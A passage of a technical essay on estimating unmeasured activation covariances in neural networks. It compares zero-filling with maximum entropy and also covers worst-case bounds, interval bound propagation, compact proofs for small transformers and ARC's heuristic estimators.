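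The value 0.81 is still a guess. If an unrecorded fourth activation drives both X and Z, then U and V are correlated and 0.81 is wrong too. The guess's plausibility also depends on whether Y influences X and Z or they influence Y.

### Longer chains

In a chain where each activation has a measured covariance only with its neighbours, the same reasoning applies link by link. For two activations further apart, we multiply the covariances along the way and divide by the variances of the activations in between:

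Cov(X₁, X₄) = Cov(X₁, X₂) Cov(X₂, X₃) Cov(X₃, X₄) / (Var(X₂) Var(X₃))

If all the variances are 1 and neighbours have correlation 0.9, activations k steps apart have correlation 0.9ᵏ. For five activations, the alternating sum X₁ − X₂ + X₃ − X₄ + X₅ then has variance

5 + 2(−4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 + 0.6561) = 1.06

Zero-filling gave −2.2. For a hundred activations, the two estimates are 5.76 and −78.2.

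Nobody has to write out the whole table to get these numbers. We can go along the chain while keeping track of the variance of the running sum and its covariance with the latest activation. Multiplying that covariance by 0.9 gives the running sum's covariance with the next activation, which is all we need to update both numbers:

| Running sum | Variance | Covariance with the latest activation |
|---|---|---|
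| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| − X₂ | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| + X₃ | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| − X₄ | 0.382 | −0.181 |
| + X₅ | 1.056 | 0.837 |

The work grows in proportion to the length of the chain. According to Christiano and colleagues, this also holds for patterns that branch like a tree, but in 2022 they did not know whether the shortcut works for other patterns.

### Loops

The maximum entropy completion has a closed formula when the pattern of measured pairs is chordal. We can draw this pattern with a dot for each variable and a line between any two whose covariance we know. It is chordal if every loop of four or more dots has a line between two dots that are not next to each other on the loop. Chains and trees have no loops, so they are chordal.

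For chordal patterns, we compute the precision matrix from every maximal group of variables whose covariances are all known. We invert each group's covariance matrix, add up the inverses, and subtract the inverses for the overlaps between groups. In the running example, the groups are {X, Y} and {Y, Z}, which overlap in Y. The middle entry of the precision matrix is therefore 5.26 + 5.26 − 1, which comes to 9.53 when calculated from the unrounded values.

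Chordal patterns have another advantage, which Grone and colleagues proved: if each fully measured group has a valid covariance matrix, so does some completion of the whole table. In any other pattern this can fail. Uhler gives the example of four variables in a ring, with correlations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9 between neighbours. Each correlation is possible on its own, but no distribution has all four. If we treat each correlation as the cosine of an angle, 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees. Three steps cover at most 78 degrees, so the first and last variables must have a correlation of at least 0.216. Exact measurements from a single distribution can't conflict like this, because the true covariance matrix is itself a completion, so a conflict means that the measurements are noisy or come from different input distributions.

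When a ring has a completion, finding it usually takes repeated adjustment. One method starts from any feasible table and sets each unmeasured cell in turn to the value that makes its two variables conditionally independent given the rest. Changing one cell disturbs this independence for the others, so the method cycles through the cells until their values settle.

Ferrante and Pavon illustrate this with four variables in a ring. Each variable has variance 5, and the covariances between neighbors are 2, 2, 2 and 1. The covariances of the two opposite pairs are unmeasured. If both start at zero, the first update changes one to 1.2 and the next changes the other to 0.968. The second round gives 1.005 and 0.999, and both values converge to 1. Solving the equations directly is less convenient, because five symmetric tables have the required zeros in their inverses and only one of them is feasible.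 Uhler cites a conjecture that implies 1,793 candidate solutions for a ring of ten variables.

This procedure needs a feasible starting point, and the zero-filled table isn't always one. Another method starts with the identity matrix as the precision matrix and adjusts the entries for one measured pair at a time until the covariances match the measured values. Speed and Kiiveri (1986) proved in *Gaussian Markov Distributions over Finite Graphs* that both methods converge. Højsgaard and Lauritzen (2021) compared modern versions in *On some algorithms for estimation in Gaussian graphical models*. They found that adjusting the covariances is extremely fast, but that a feasible start can be hard to find when there are more variables than observations. Their version of the precision-matrix method avoids inverting large matrices, which makes it practical for large tables with few measured pairs.

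### When do the two defaults agree?

Zero-filling a covariance table gives the same result as maximum entropy exactly when the zero-filled table is feasible (every weighted sum of the variables has positive variance) and its inverse has a zero in every unmeasured cell. The simplest example is a table where we know only the variances. More generally, the two methods agree whenever no path of nonzero measured correlations connects the two variables in any unmeasured pair. They always disagree for a chain of three or more activations where only the correlations between neighbours are measured and none of them is zero.

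Maximum entropy can also fill in zeros because different routes cancel. In a ring of four variables with correlations of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, each pair of opposite variables has one route that contributes 0.09 and another that contributes −0.09, so the maximum-entropy completion puts zeros in both empty cells.

The choice between maximum entropy and zero-filling matters more when the measured correlations are strong. If the two correlations in the running example were 0.3 instead of 0.9, maximum entropy would set r to 0.09, and the variance of X − 2Y + Z would be 3.78, compared with 3.6 under zero-filling. That difference would rarely matter. When the two measured correlations are equal, the zero-filled table becomes impossible once they exceed about 0.71.

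### When there is no maximum

Sometimes none of the distributions that match the given cumulants has the most entropy. This happens for the variable in the earlier example of an impossible square, which has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. The exponential form would need a term in x⁴. If its coefficient is positive, the total probability is infinite. If it is negative, extreme values are rarer than in a Gaussian, but a fourth cumulant of 100 requires them to be much more common.

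Christiano and colleagues show what happens instead, and a symmetrical version of their construction simplifies the numbers. Suppose a Gaussian's value is replaced, once in a million times, with one near 100 or −100. This adds 100 to the average of X⁴ but only 0.01 to the variance, which a slightly narrower Gaussian offsets. Making the exceptions rarer and larger, such as one time in 10¹⁰ and near 1,000 or −1,000, increases the entropy. The entropy gets ever closer to that of a plain Gaussian but never reaches it, because a Gaussian's fourth cumulant is 0. The average of X⁶ grows from about a million to about 100 million, and keeps growing without limit as the exceptions become rarer and larger. Cumulant propagation estimates this average at 1,515, which is impossible, but an infinite estimate is hardly more useful.

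This can't happen with on/off units, since they have no extreme values, but they can require too much computation. In general, calculating Z requires summing one term for every pattern of activity, about a million terms for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. Knowing more doesn't necessarily make the calculation easier. Suppose we know the joint distribution of any five of six variables and want the average product of all six. A maximum-entropy distribution exists, but Christiano and colleagues know of no way to approximate the average product under it without an exponential amount of computation.

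### One layer at a time

A neural network makes the problem harder, because even a simple distribution of inputs soon becomes complicated as it passes through the layers. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, describes methods that simplify the distribution after every layer. The deduction step computes exactly how the layer changes the current distribution, or at least the statistics that matter. The projection step then replaces the result with the closest member of some simple family of distributions.

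Covariance propagation fits this description if the family is all Gaussians and "closest" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. The closest Gaussian has the same mean and covariance as the original distribution, and it is also the maximum-entropy distribution for those statistics. The projection therefore keeps the means and covariances and discards everything else. Every intermediate result is a valid distribution, so impossible variances never appear, but the method has to track the covariance of every pair of units in a layer.

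A single unit is enough to show how the error arises. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then ReLU(X) has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The projection replaces ReLU(X) with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which is negative about 25% of the time, although ReLU(X) never is. Applying ReLU again should change nothing, because ReLU(X) has no negative values, but the estimated mean rises from 0.399 to 0.485.

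If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix A and adds a vector b, the mean μ becomes Aμ + b and the covariance matrix Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The covariance between two units after ReLU has no closed formula, so it requires numerical integration in two dimensions. Applying ReLU to one unit at a time and projecting after each instead keeps the formulas simple but adds many more projections. Wu prefers numerical integration and expects it to be more accurate.

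Covariance propagation's advantage over sampling is clearest for rare events. A network that computes ReLU(x − 10) on a standard Gaussian input has a nonzero output with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, yet covariance propagation can distinguish it from a network that always outputs 0.

Keeping third- and fourth-order cumulants as well is the obvious way to improve the method, but Wu notes that cumulant propagation beyond the second order has no neat interpretation as a projection. A possible reason, suggested by the fourth-cumulant example, is that there may be no maximum-entropy distribution to project onto. Wu's thesis suggests using richer families of distributions instead, such as mixtures of Gaussians, which can represent a unit that is usually near zero and occasionally very active.

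## What can be concluded with no default at all?

Without a default, the correlation between X and Z stays unknown, but the two measured correlations still limit it. To find the limits, we can split X and Z as before, now writing a and b for their correlations with Y:

X = aY + U, Z = bY + V

U and V have variances 1 − a² and 1 − b², and r = ab + Cov(U, V). The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so r must lie in the range

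ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

U and V can have any correlation from −1 to 1, so every value in this range is possible.

In the running example, a and b are both 0.9, so the correlation between X and Z is within 0.81 ± 0.19, or 0.62 to 1. X and Z must therefore be strongly correlated, and the zero that zero-filling would put in the cell is impossible. The variance of X − 2Y + Z must be between 0.04 and 0.8. If the measured correlations were both 0.3, the range would be 0.09 ± 0.91, or −0.82 to 1, which excludes very few values. Two measured correlations determine the sign of the third only when a² + b² is more than 1.

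Maximum entropy's answer, 0.81, is exactly in the middle of the range. The determinant it maximizes is a quadratic in r that equals zero at both ends, so it has to peak halfway. This stops being true when several cells are empty. In a chain where neighbours have correlation 0.9, we can find the range for two activations further apart by adding angles, as in the ring of four variables:

| Links between the two activations | Feasible correlation | Midpoint | Maximum entropy |
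|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.22 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −0.23 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 7 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.48 |

After seven links, the measurements don't constrain the correlation between the two ends of the chain, even though each link is strong. Maximum entropy still gives a correlation of 0.48, which comes entirely from the default.

### Rare events

Even if we knew a variance exactly, a wide range of tail probabilities would still be possible. A Gaussian variable has a 0.00135 chance of being at least three standard deviations above its mean. If we know only the mean and variance, the best upper bound on the chance of being at least k standard deviations above the mean is 1/(1 + k²), which is Cantelli's inequality. For k = 3 this is 0.1, about 74 times the Gaussian figure. A variable reaches this bound exactly if it is 3 standard deviations above its mean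 a tenth of the time and a third of a standard deviation below it otherwise.

The gap widens farther from the mean. At ten standard deviations, the Gaussian tail probability is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, while Cantelli's upper bound is 1/101, or about 1%.

Uncertainty about the correlation adds to uncertainty about the shape of the distribution. Suppose that X, Y and Z have mean 0 and that a unit switches on when X − 2Y + Z reaches 2. How often the unit switches on depends on both the correlations between the variables and the shape of their distribution.

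| Assumption | Chance of switching on |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, r = 0.62 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Gaussian, r = 0.81 (maximum entropy) | 0.001 |
| Gaussian, r = 1 | 0.013 |
| None | 0 to 0.17 |

Zero-filling gives no answer here because it produces a negative variance. Maximum entropy gives a plausible-looking 0.001, but the true rate could be more than 160 times higher without contradicting any measurement. Means and covariances alone can't provide a useful guarantee about rare failures.

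### Events that happen together

Fréchet's bounds limit the probability that several events all happen, using only their individual probabilities. If n events have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the probability that all of them happen is at most the smallest pᵢ and at least the larger of zero and p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1). The catastrophe detector imagined by ARC has three one-in-a-million conditions, so the probability that all three hold is between 0 and 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻¹⁸ under independence.

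Knowing how often each pair of conditions holds together would lower the upper limit on how often all three do. If each pair held together for one input in 10¹², all three could hold together no more often than that. But confirming that rate by sampling would take about 10¹² inputs, and the limit would still be a million times the estimate that assumes independence.

Without a default, the range of possible answers can also be wide for more common events. Take the three units from earlier that are each on for 10% of inputs, with each pair on together for 5%. All three are on together for somewhere between 0% and 5% of inputs, so if two are on, the chance that the third is on can be anything from 0% to 100%. The earlier answers of 26% and 74% both came from the defaults.

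The result is very different if the detector flags an output when *any* of the three conditions holds. The rate is then between 10⁻⁶, if the conditions always coincide, and 3 × 10⁻⁶, if no two ever do. Independence gives a rate just below 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the worst case is only slightly higher.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues generalized this contrast in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009). They consider a cost that depends on which of n events happen, where only the probability of each event is known. Their correlation gap is the highest expected cost under any form of dependence, divided by the expected cost under independence. They renamed this ratio the price of correlations in *Price of Correlations in Stochastic Optimization* (2012).

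The gap is small for functions that never decrease when another event happens and have diminishing returns, meaning that an extra event adds less when more events have already happened. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the gap for these functions is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The "any" detector approaches this bound when n events each have probability 1/n and n is large. The chance that at least one event happens is then 1 if the events never overlap, but only about 0.63 if they are independent.

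When each extra event adds more cost than the last, the gap between the expected cost under independence and under correlation can grow exponentially with the number of events. In one published example, here with 20 customers, each customer orders one unit with probability 1/2. A supplier can buy up to 19 units of capacity in advance for 1 each, or all 20 for 22. Any unit still missing at the last minute costs 2²⁰, about a million. If orders are independent, the chance that all 20 customers order is 1 in 2²⁰, so buying 19 units has an expected cost of 19 + 1 = 20 and looks like the best choice. If the customers always order together, all 20 order half the time, and the same choice has an expected cost of 524,307.

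A detector that needs several conditions to hold at once is the same kind of case as the supplier, because it triggers only when the last condition is met. For the other kind of cost, assuming independence won't underestimate the cost by much, but it may still overestimate it badly. If the n events of probability 1/n always happen together, the chance of at least one is 1/n, far below the roughly 0.63 that independence gives.

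### How interval bounds lose correlations

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and upper limit for each activation, layer by layer. It assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed, but it discards all relations between activations.

Suppose one unit computes x and another computes −x, where x is between −1 and 1. Both have the interval [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for their sum, although the sum is always 0. This is the dependency problem, which *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes as treating each appearance of a variable as an independent variable. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that it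 also affects slopes, with an example of a network that always outputs 0 but for which interval arithmetic allows a slope anywhere from −1 to 1.

"Independent" has two meanings here. In interval arithmetic, it means that each quantity can take its worst value regardless of the others, so the sum of 100 activations between −1 and 1 has the interval [−100, 100]. If the activations were statistically independent and each equally likely to be −1 or 1, the sum would have a standard deviation of 10 and would almost never go beyond 40 in either direction. This range is narrower because assuming statistical independence lets errors cancel, which interval arithmetic never allows.

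Depth makes the intervals looser because, at each layer, the calculation replaces the true set of possible activations with a box around it. Suppose two activations can be anywhere in a square from −1 to 1, and a layer rotates the square by 45 degrees. The smallest box around the resulting diamond runs from −√2 to √2. If the next layer rotates by another 45 degrees, the box grows to run from −2 to 2, but the two rotations together make a quarter turn, which maps the original square onto itself. After eight layers, every point is back where it started, but the interval is 16 times too wide.

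*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives the growth rate of interval bounds when each layer is a random rotation of n activations. Each layer widens the bounds by a factor of about √(2n/π), while the true range widens by that factor only once, however many layers there are. With 256 activations the factor is about 13, so after ten layers the bounds have grown by a factor of about 10¹¹.

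That theorem covers networks without a nonlinear function, but experiments with ReLU networks show similar results. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that before training, the bounds get looser exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses a simple formula for how loose the bounds are when the input region is very small. An input's effect on the output is the sum of positive and negative contributions from all the paths through the network, but interval bounds add the absolute values of these contributions. For x and −x, the contributions are 1 and −1, so the true effect is 0 but the bounds use 2.

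Tracking the variables that activations share removes much of the error. Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic, which writes each activation as a weighted sum of shared variables and turns it into an interval only at the end. For example, they add 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, with x, y and z each between −1 and 1. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives [−5, 9], while affine arithmetic first simplifies the sum to 2 + z, which gives the correct range, [1, 3]. The method is exact for a linear layer. A ReLU that might be on or off isn't linear, so the method approximates it with a linear function and adds a new variable for the error, which makes the sums longer as the network gets deeper.

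Another option is to train the network so that its bounds are tight. Krukowski and colleagues say that interval bounds work reasonably well for networks trained this way but fail for ordinarily trained ones, which most interpretability researchers study.

Researchers have since applied verification to parts of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can be from GPT-2's real activations when synonyms replace words in the input. Both the proven bounds and the errors that adversarial inputs actually produce grow in later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. At layer 6, only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20. Their verifier doesn't yet scale to a full model, so they built the region of possible activations separately at each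 layer instead of carrying it through from the input.

### Proofs about one small transformer

If we understand how a particular network works, we should be able to prove more about it than we could with generic bounds. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) using very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained 151 of them to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

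A compact proof of a model's accuracy has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program, given any model's weights, never returns a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on one model's weights, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. The proof is about as long as this calculation, so a "compact" proof is one that takes little computation. The program assumes that any part of the model the researchers don't understand lowers accuracy as much as possible.

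The obvious program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, and finds the exact accuracy. A faster one uses two facts about how these models work. First, the output combines three parts: one sets how much attention (weight) each number gets, another sets what each number contributes when it gets attention, and the third carries the last number directly to the output. Because of this structure, if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, made from the same numbers but with at most three different values, it is also right on the original input. Second, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the program can assume the worst order. Its work grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and it proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

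Proofs that need even less compute also use the fact that the models give much more attention to larger numbers, which lets the program handle all the numbers well below the largest together by assuming the worst about them. But these proofs have to find the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which brings back the problem of x and −x. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without checking every combination of the three variables. We could add the minimum of f to the minimum of g, but the two minima may use different values of y. If f is y and g is −y, with y between −1 and 1, this gives −2 when the true minimum is 0.

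Gross and colleagues reduce the error by averaging g over z and moving that average into the first term before taking the minima. In the example, both terms become 0 and so does the answer. On the real models, this raised the proven accuracy of one of their least compute-intensive strategies from 35% to 70%.

Some errors have no such fix. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one component of the product is about 620 times larger than the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation. If we instead simplify each matrix separately and assume the errors combine in the worst way, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guarantees practically nothing. In an example from Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides for a talk on this research, the exact value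 is about 1.8 and the matrix-by-matrix bound is about 97.

The main reason ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives for thinking that proofs won't work for large networks is that a proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those that have nothing to do with its behaviour. ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, prefers to estimate these interactions by presuming independence.

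### The same task with independence presumed

Wu (2024), who later wrote the thesis on deduction-projection estimators, tried ARC's approach on a transformer with the same architecture in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*. The model picks the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64, and the goal is to estimate its "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the right answer.

Wu represents the distribution of each quantity by ten equally likely values. To combine two quantities, the method assumes they are independent, computes all 100 combinations, sorts them and averages them in groups of ten. It starts from the exact attention scores, given the largest number and the last one. It then assumes independence repeatedly. For instance, it treats the attention an input number gets as independent of what the model copies from it, even though both depend on that number.

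The estimate for the trained model was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. A model that is almost always right is an easy test, so Wu also made 100 worse versions by adding random noise to every weight. On these, the estimate was on average 2.5 percentage points too high.

| Method | Result | True value | Cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ operations | The exact accuracy |
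| Proof using the two facts about the model | 95.3% | 99.92% | 2²⁵ operations | At least this accuracy |
| Cheaper proof with the averaging trick | 70% | 99.92% | 2²¹ operations | At least this accuracy |
| Cheaper proof without it | 35% | 99.92% | 2²¹ operations | At least this accuracy |
| Wu's estimate | 99.992% | 99.990% | About 3 seconds | Nothing |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it uses a different model and a different measure of accuracy, but the contrast is still large. The 95.3% proof allows an error rate almost 60 times the real one, while Wu's estimate is nearly exact on the trained model. On the noisy models, however, Wu's estimate tends to be too optimistic, which is dangerous when estimating safety, and the method gives no sign of when this happens. For an ordinary accuracy figure, random sampling is more practical than either approach. Wu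 used 10,000 random inputs per noisy model to get the true values.

Later proofs cover somewhat harder networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that one of its layers approximates an integral, with each neuron acting as a thin rectangle under a curve. They used the known error of such approximations to bound the layer's behaviour without trying every pair of numbers. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them. The proof ran only three times faster than checking every input. They couldn't get any useful bound from two earlier explanations of the same kind of network,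 which suggests that those explanations were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs mainly as a test of how good an explanation is.

Researchers had to design each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The error limit for each layer is the previous layer's limit multiplied by the most that the layer can amplify a difference, plus any new error. If every layer can double a difference, an error in the first layer can be 1,024 times larger ten layers later. The resulting bounds are informative for some single layers but not for a whole model, even a small one that writes children's stories.

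### A worst-case argument for maximum entropy

So far, working without a default has given safe but wide ranges. For one kind of question, however, the worst case determines a single answer, the maximum-entropy distribution.

Suppose we must choose a distribution q before observing x, and our loss is then −log q(x). This log loss is small when q gave x a high probability and large when it gave x a low one. With base-2 logarithms, it is roughly the number of bits needed to record x using a code designed for q. If the true distribution could be any that fits the measurements, which q has the smallest worst-case expected loss?

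For the Gaussian maximum-entropy completion, with mean μ and precision matrix K, the loss on x is a constant plus ½(x − μ)ᵀK(x − μ). If the true covariance matrix is Σ, the expected loss is

constant + ½ tr(KΣ), where tr(KΣ) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼΣᵢⱼ

The last expression multiplies each entry of K by the matching entry of the true covariance matrix and adds up the results. K is zero in every unmeasured cell, so the expected loss depends only on what we measured. It is the same whether r is 0.62, 0.81 or 1, even if the true distribution isn't Gaussian.

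If the true distribution is the maximum-entropy distribution p, any other distribution q has a higher expected log loss than p, because the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is positive when q differs from p. The worst-case expected loss of q is therefore higher than that of p, whose expected loss is the same in every case. So p minimizes the worst-case expected log loss.

The table compares three Gaussian guesses in the running example, using natural logarithms:

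| True r | Loss if we guess 0.7 | Loss if we guess 0.81 | Loss if we guess 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 2.03 | 2.60 | 3.37 |
| 0.81 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 3.77 | 2.60 | 2.15 |

The other guesses do better if they err in the right direction and worse otherwise, whereas 0.81 always costs 2.60.

In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) trace the result to Topsøe in 1979. They show that the same argument works whenever the measurements are averages, because the maximum-entropy distribution then has an exponential form. They don't claim that this settles whether to use maximum entropy, and they note that choosing by the worst case has its own problems.

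One such problem is that a constant loss isn't necessarily small. If r is almost 1, X and Z are nearly identical, and someone who knew this could predict them with a loss much lower than 2.60. The guarantee fixes our loss, but it doesn't limit how much lower the loss could have been if we had known r.

The argument also depends on the log loss. Grünwald and Dawid extend it to other penalties, but each penalty has its own version of entropy and can lead to a different distribution. Suppose we know a variable's mean and variance and want to guess how often it is at least three standard deviations above its mean, and the penalty is the squared error. The true frequency could be anything from 0 to 0.1, so 0.05 is the guess with the smallest worst-case penalty. The Gaussian, which minimizes the worst-case log loss, gives 0.00135.

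## Can any default be justified in advance?

The worst-case argument for maximum entropy works only when the penalty is log loss, so a general-purpose default needs a broader justification. Most attempts to provide one start from the principle of indifference, which is that we should give two possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to think one is more likely than the other.

### Indifference and counting

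Christiano, Neyman and Xu's argument for guessing a correlation of zero rests on indifference between positive and negative values. Jaynes extended indifference to cases where we have already measured something. If we ran the earlier unit, which outputs 0, 1 or 2, on 1,000 inputs and kept only the average output of 0.5, many lists of outputs would fit that average. Lists with 616 zeros, 268 ones and 116 twos, the maximum-entropy frequencies, outnumber those with 500 zeros and 500 ones by about 10⁸⁹ to 1. If all lists with this average are equally likely, the true frequencies are almost certainly close to the maximum-entropy ones.

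But the argument assumes that every list is equally likely, which nobody has shown. That is equivalent to treating each output as an independent draw from three equally likely values, so the argument assumes the indifference it is meant to support. Training could easily produce a unit that outputs only 0 and 2, no matter how many other lists have the same average.

### Consistency axioms

Shore and Johnson (1980), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, tried to do without indifference. They looked for rules that give the same answer when someone solves the same problem in two ways, and set four requirements:

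- The rule gives a single answer.
- Changing the coordinates doesn't change the answer.
- Given separate information about two separate systems, we get the same result whether we treat them one at a time or together.
- Given separate information about different groups of outcomes, we get the same result whether we treat each group by itself or all of them at once.

They argued that when the information consists of averages, the only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the distribution with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from some starting distribution. If the starting distribution is uniform, this rule is maximum entropy.

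For missing correlations, the third requirement matters most. It is compelling if we know that two systems are independent. Uffink (1995), in *Can the Maximum Entropy Principle Be Explained as a Consistency Requirement?*, objected that Shore and Johnson also apply it when we merely don't know of a connection. If we apply it only to systems that we know are independent, a whole family of other rules also satisfies the requirements. The theorem therefore assumes that we should presume independence, so we can't use it to justify that presumption to someone who doubts it.

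There is also a practical argument for having a default. An engineer deciding whether a network fails rarely enough to release can't do much with a failure rate "between 0 and 0.17". A default gives the engineer one number to act on, and anyone who notices a relation can revise it. This is a good reason to have some default, but it doesn't help in choosing one, and nobody will revise the number unless they look for relations.

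### Guesses that we know will move

Maximum entropy can also conflict with ordinary probability theory. Before we measure anything about the unit that outputs 0, 1 or 2, maximum entropy gives each output a probability of 1/3. Now suppose we are about to measure its average output. The probability of a 1 will then change as follows:

| Measured average | Maximum-entropy probability of a 1 |
|---|---|
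| 0.1 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.268 |
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | 0.268 |
| 1.9 | 0.084 |

Every measured average except exactly 1 lowers the probability. But today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities we might hold after the measurement, weighted by how likely each is. Both can be true only if we are already certain that the measured average will be exactly 1. Friedman and Shimony (1971) made this objection in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory*.

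Defenders of maximum entropy replied that the average is a constraint on our probabilities, not an event with its own probability. This reply is weak for neural networks, where the average over a set of inputs is a fact that anyone with the network can compute. Seidenfeld's *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) showed that even when the average has been observed over repeated trials, the maximum-entropy predictions don't match any Bayesian model in which the order of the trials is irrelevant.

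Guessing zero for a covariance does better in one respect, because a measurement could move the guess either way. But if we need the covariance's square, any nonzero measurement will raise the estimate. In the earlier random network with 256 units per layer, the covariances are about 1/16 in magnitude, so the squares of all 32,640 add up to about 127, while zero-filling gives 0. The default can therefore be right on average for each covariance and still be certain to underestimate the sum of their squares.

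### Can an estimator avoid predictable errors?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, turned a similar idea into a requirement: a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. They would like every estimator to satisfy

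G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In words, our best guess of what the estimate will be after we read more arguments should be the present estimate.

One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any digit is calculated, each counts as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which returns it to 90. The true sum is 78, but nobody could have predicted at the start that the estimate would fall.

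They propose a second requirement, error orthogonality, which says that a good estimator's errors on Y should be uncorrelated with its estimates of X. If the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of X was high, adding a multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

To meet either requirement, the estimator must estimate its own output. A program could pass the first one by treating expressions that contain G as a special case, without becoming any better at estimation. It is also hard to analyse how a complicated program will estimate its own output. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external test called accuracy, which requires the estimator's errors over a specified collection of problems to be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors.

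This test was too demanding even for the simple problem of estimating the average product of several jointly Gaussian variables. Researchers proved that finding an accurate estimator that is a weighted sum of the predictors is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle. They suspect that finding any other kind of accurate estimator is also infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on this work rejects accuracy as a definition of unpredictable errors and leaves the right definition open.

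### Neurons or features?

"Presume independence" isn't a complete instruction, because the result depends on which variables we use. Suppose X and Z are independent, with variances 4 and 1. Their sum and difference both have variance 5, and

Cov(X + Z, X − Z) = Var(X) − Var(Z) = 3

so X + Z and X − Z have a correlation of 3/5 = 0.6. If X and Z are features that a sparse autoencoder has found, and the sum and difference are the activations of two neurons, then independent features produce correlated neurons. A researcher who presumes that neurons are independent and one who presumes that features are independent are making contradictory claims about the same network.

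If X and Z had equal variances, their sum and difference would be uncorrelated but usually still dependent. For example, if X and Z are each 1 or −1 and their sum is 2, their difference must be 0. When X and Z are independent, their sum and difference are also independent only if X and Z are Gaussian.

Maximum entropy is less sensitive to changes like this. Rewriting the variables as sums and differences changes the entropy of every candidate distribution by the same amount, so the same distribution has the highest entropy as long as the measurements stay the same. Suppose we know only that two neurons, X + Z and X − Z, each have variance 5. This implies that Cov(X, Z) = 0 and that Var(X) + Var(Z) = 5, but not how the total variance divides between X and Z. Maximum entropy sets the covariance of the two neurons to zero, which gives both features a variance of 2.5. This answer is the same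 in either description, but it is wrong because the true variances are 4 and 1.

Even maximum entropy can give different answers after a nonlinear change of variable. If we know only that an activation lies between 0 and 1, maximum entropy makes it uniform and gives it a 1/2 chance of being below 1/2. If we describe the same activation by its square, maximum entropy makes the square uniform and gives it a 1/4 chance of being below 1/4. But the square is below 1/4 exactly when the activation is below 1/2, so the same event gets two different probabilities. Seidenfeld showed that the answer can also depend on how finely we divide up the possibilities. Shore and Johnson avoid the dependence on coordinates by transforming the starting distribution along with the variable, but choosing that distribution requires another default.

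### Keeping the whole set

Walley (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that ignorance should be represented by a set of distributions and not reduced to a single one. Someone who has seen about 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses of a coin and someone who has never seen the coin may both give heads a probability of 1/2, so that number doesn't distinguish between them. Walley instead uses two prices for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens: the most a person would pay to buy it and the least they would accept to sell it. For the person who knows nothing about the coin, these can be 0 and 1.

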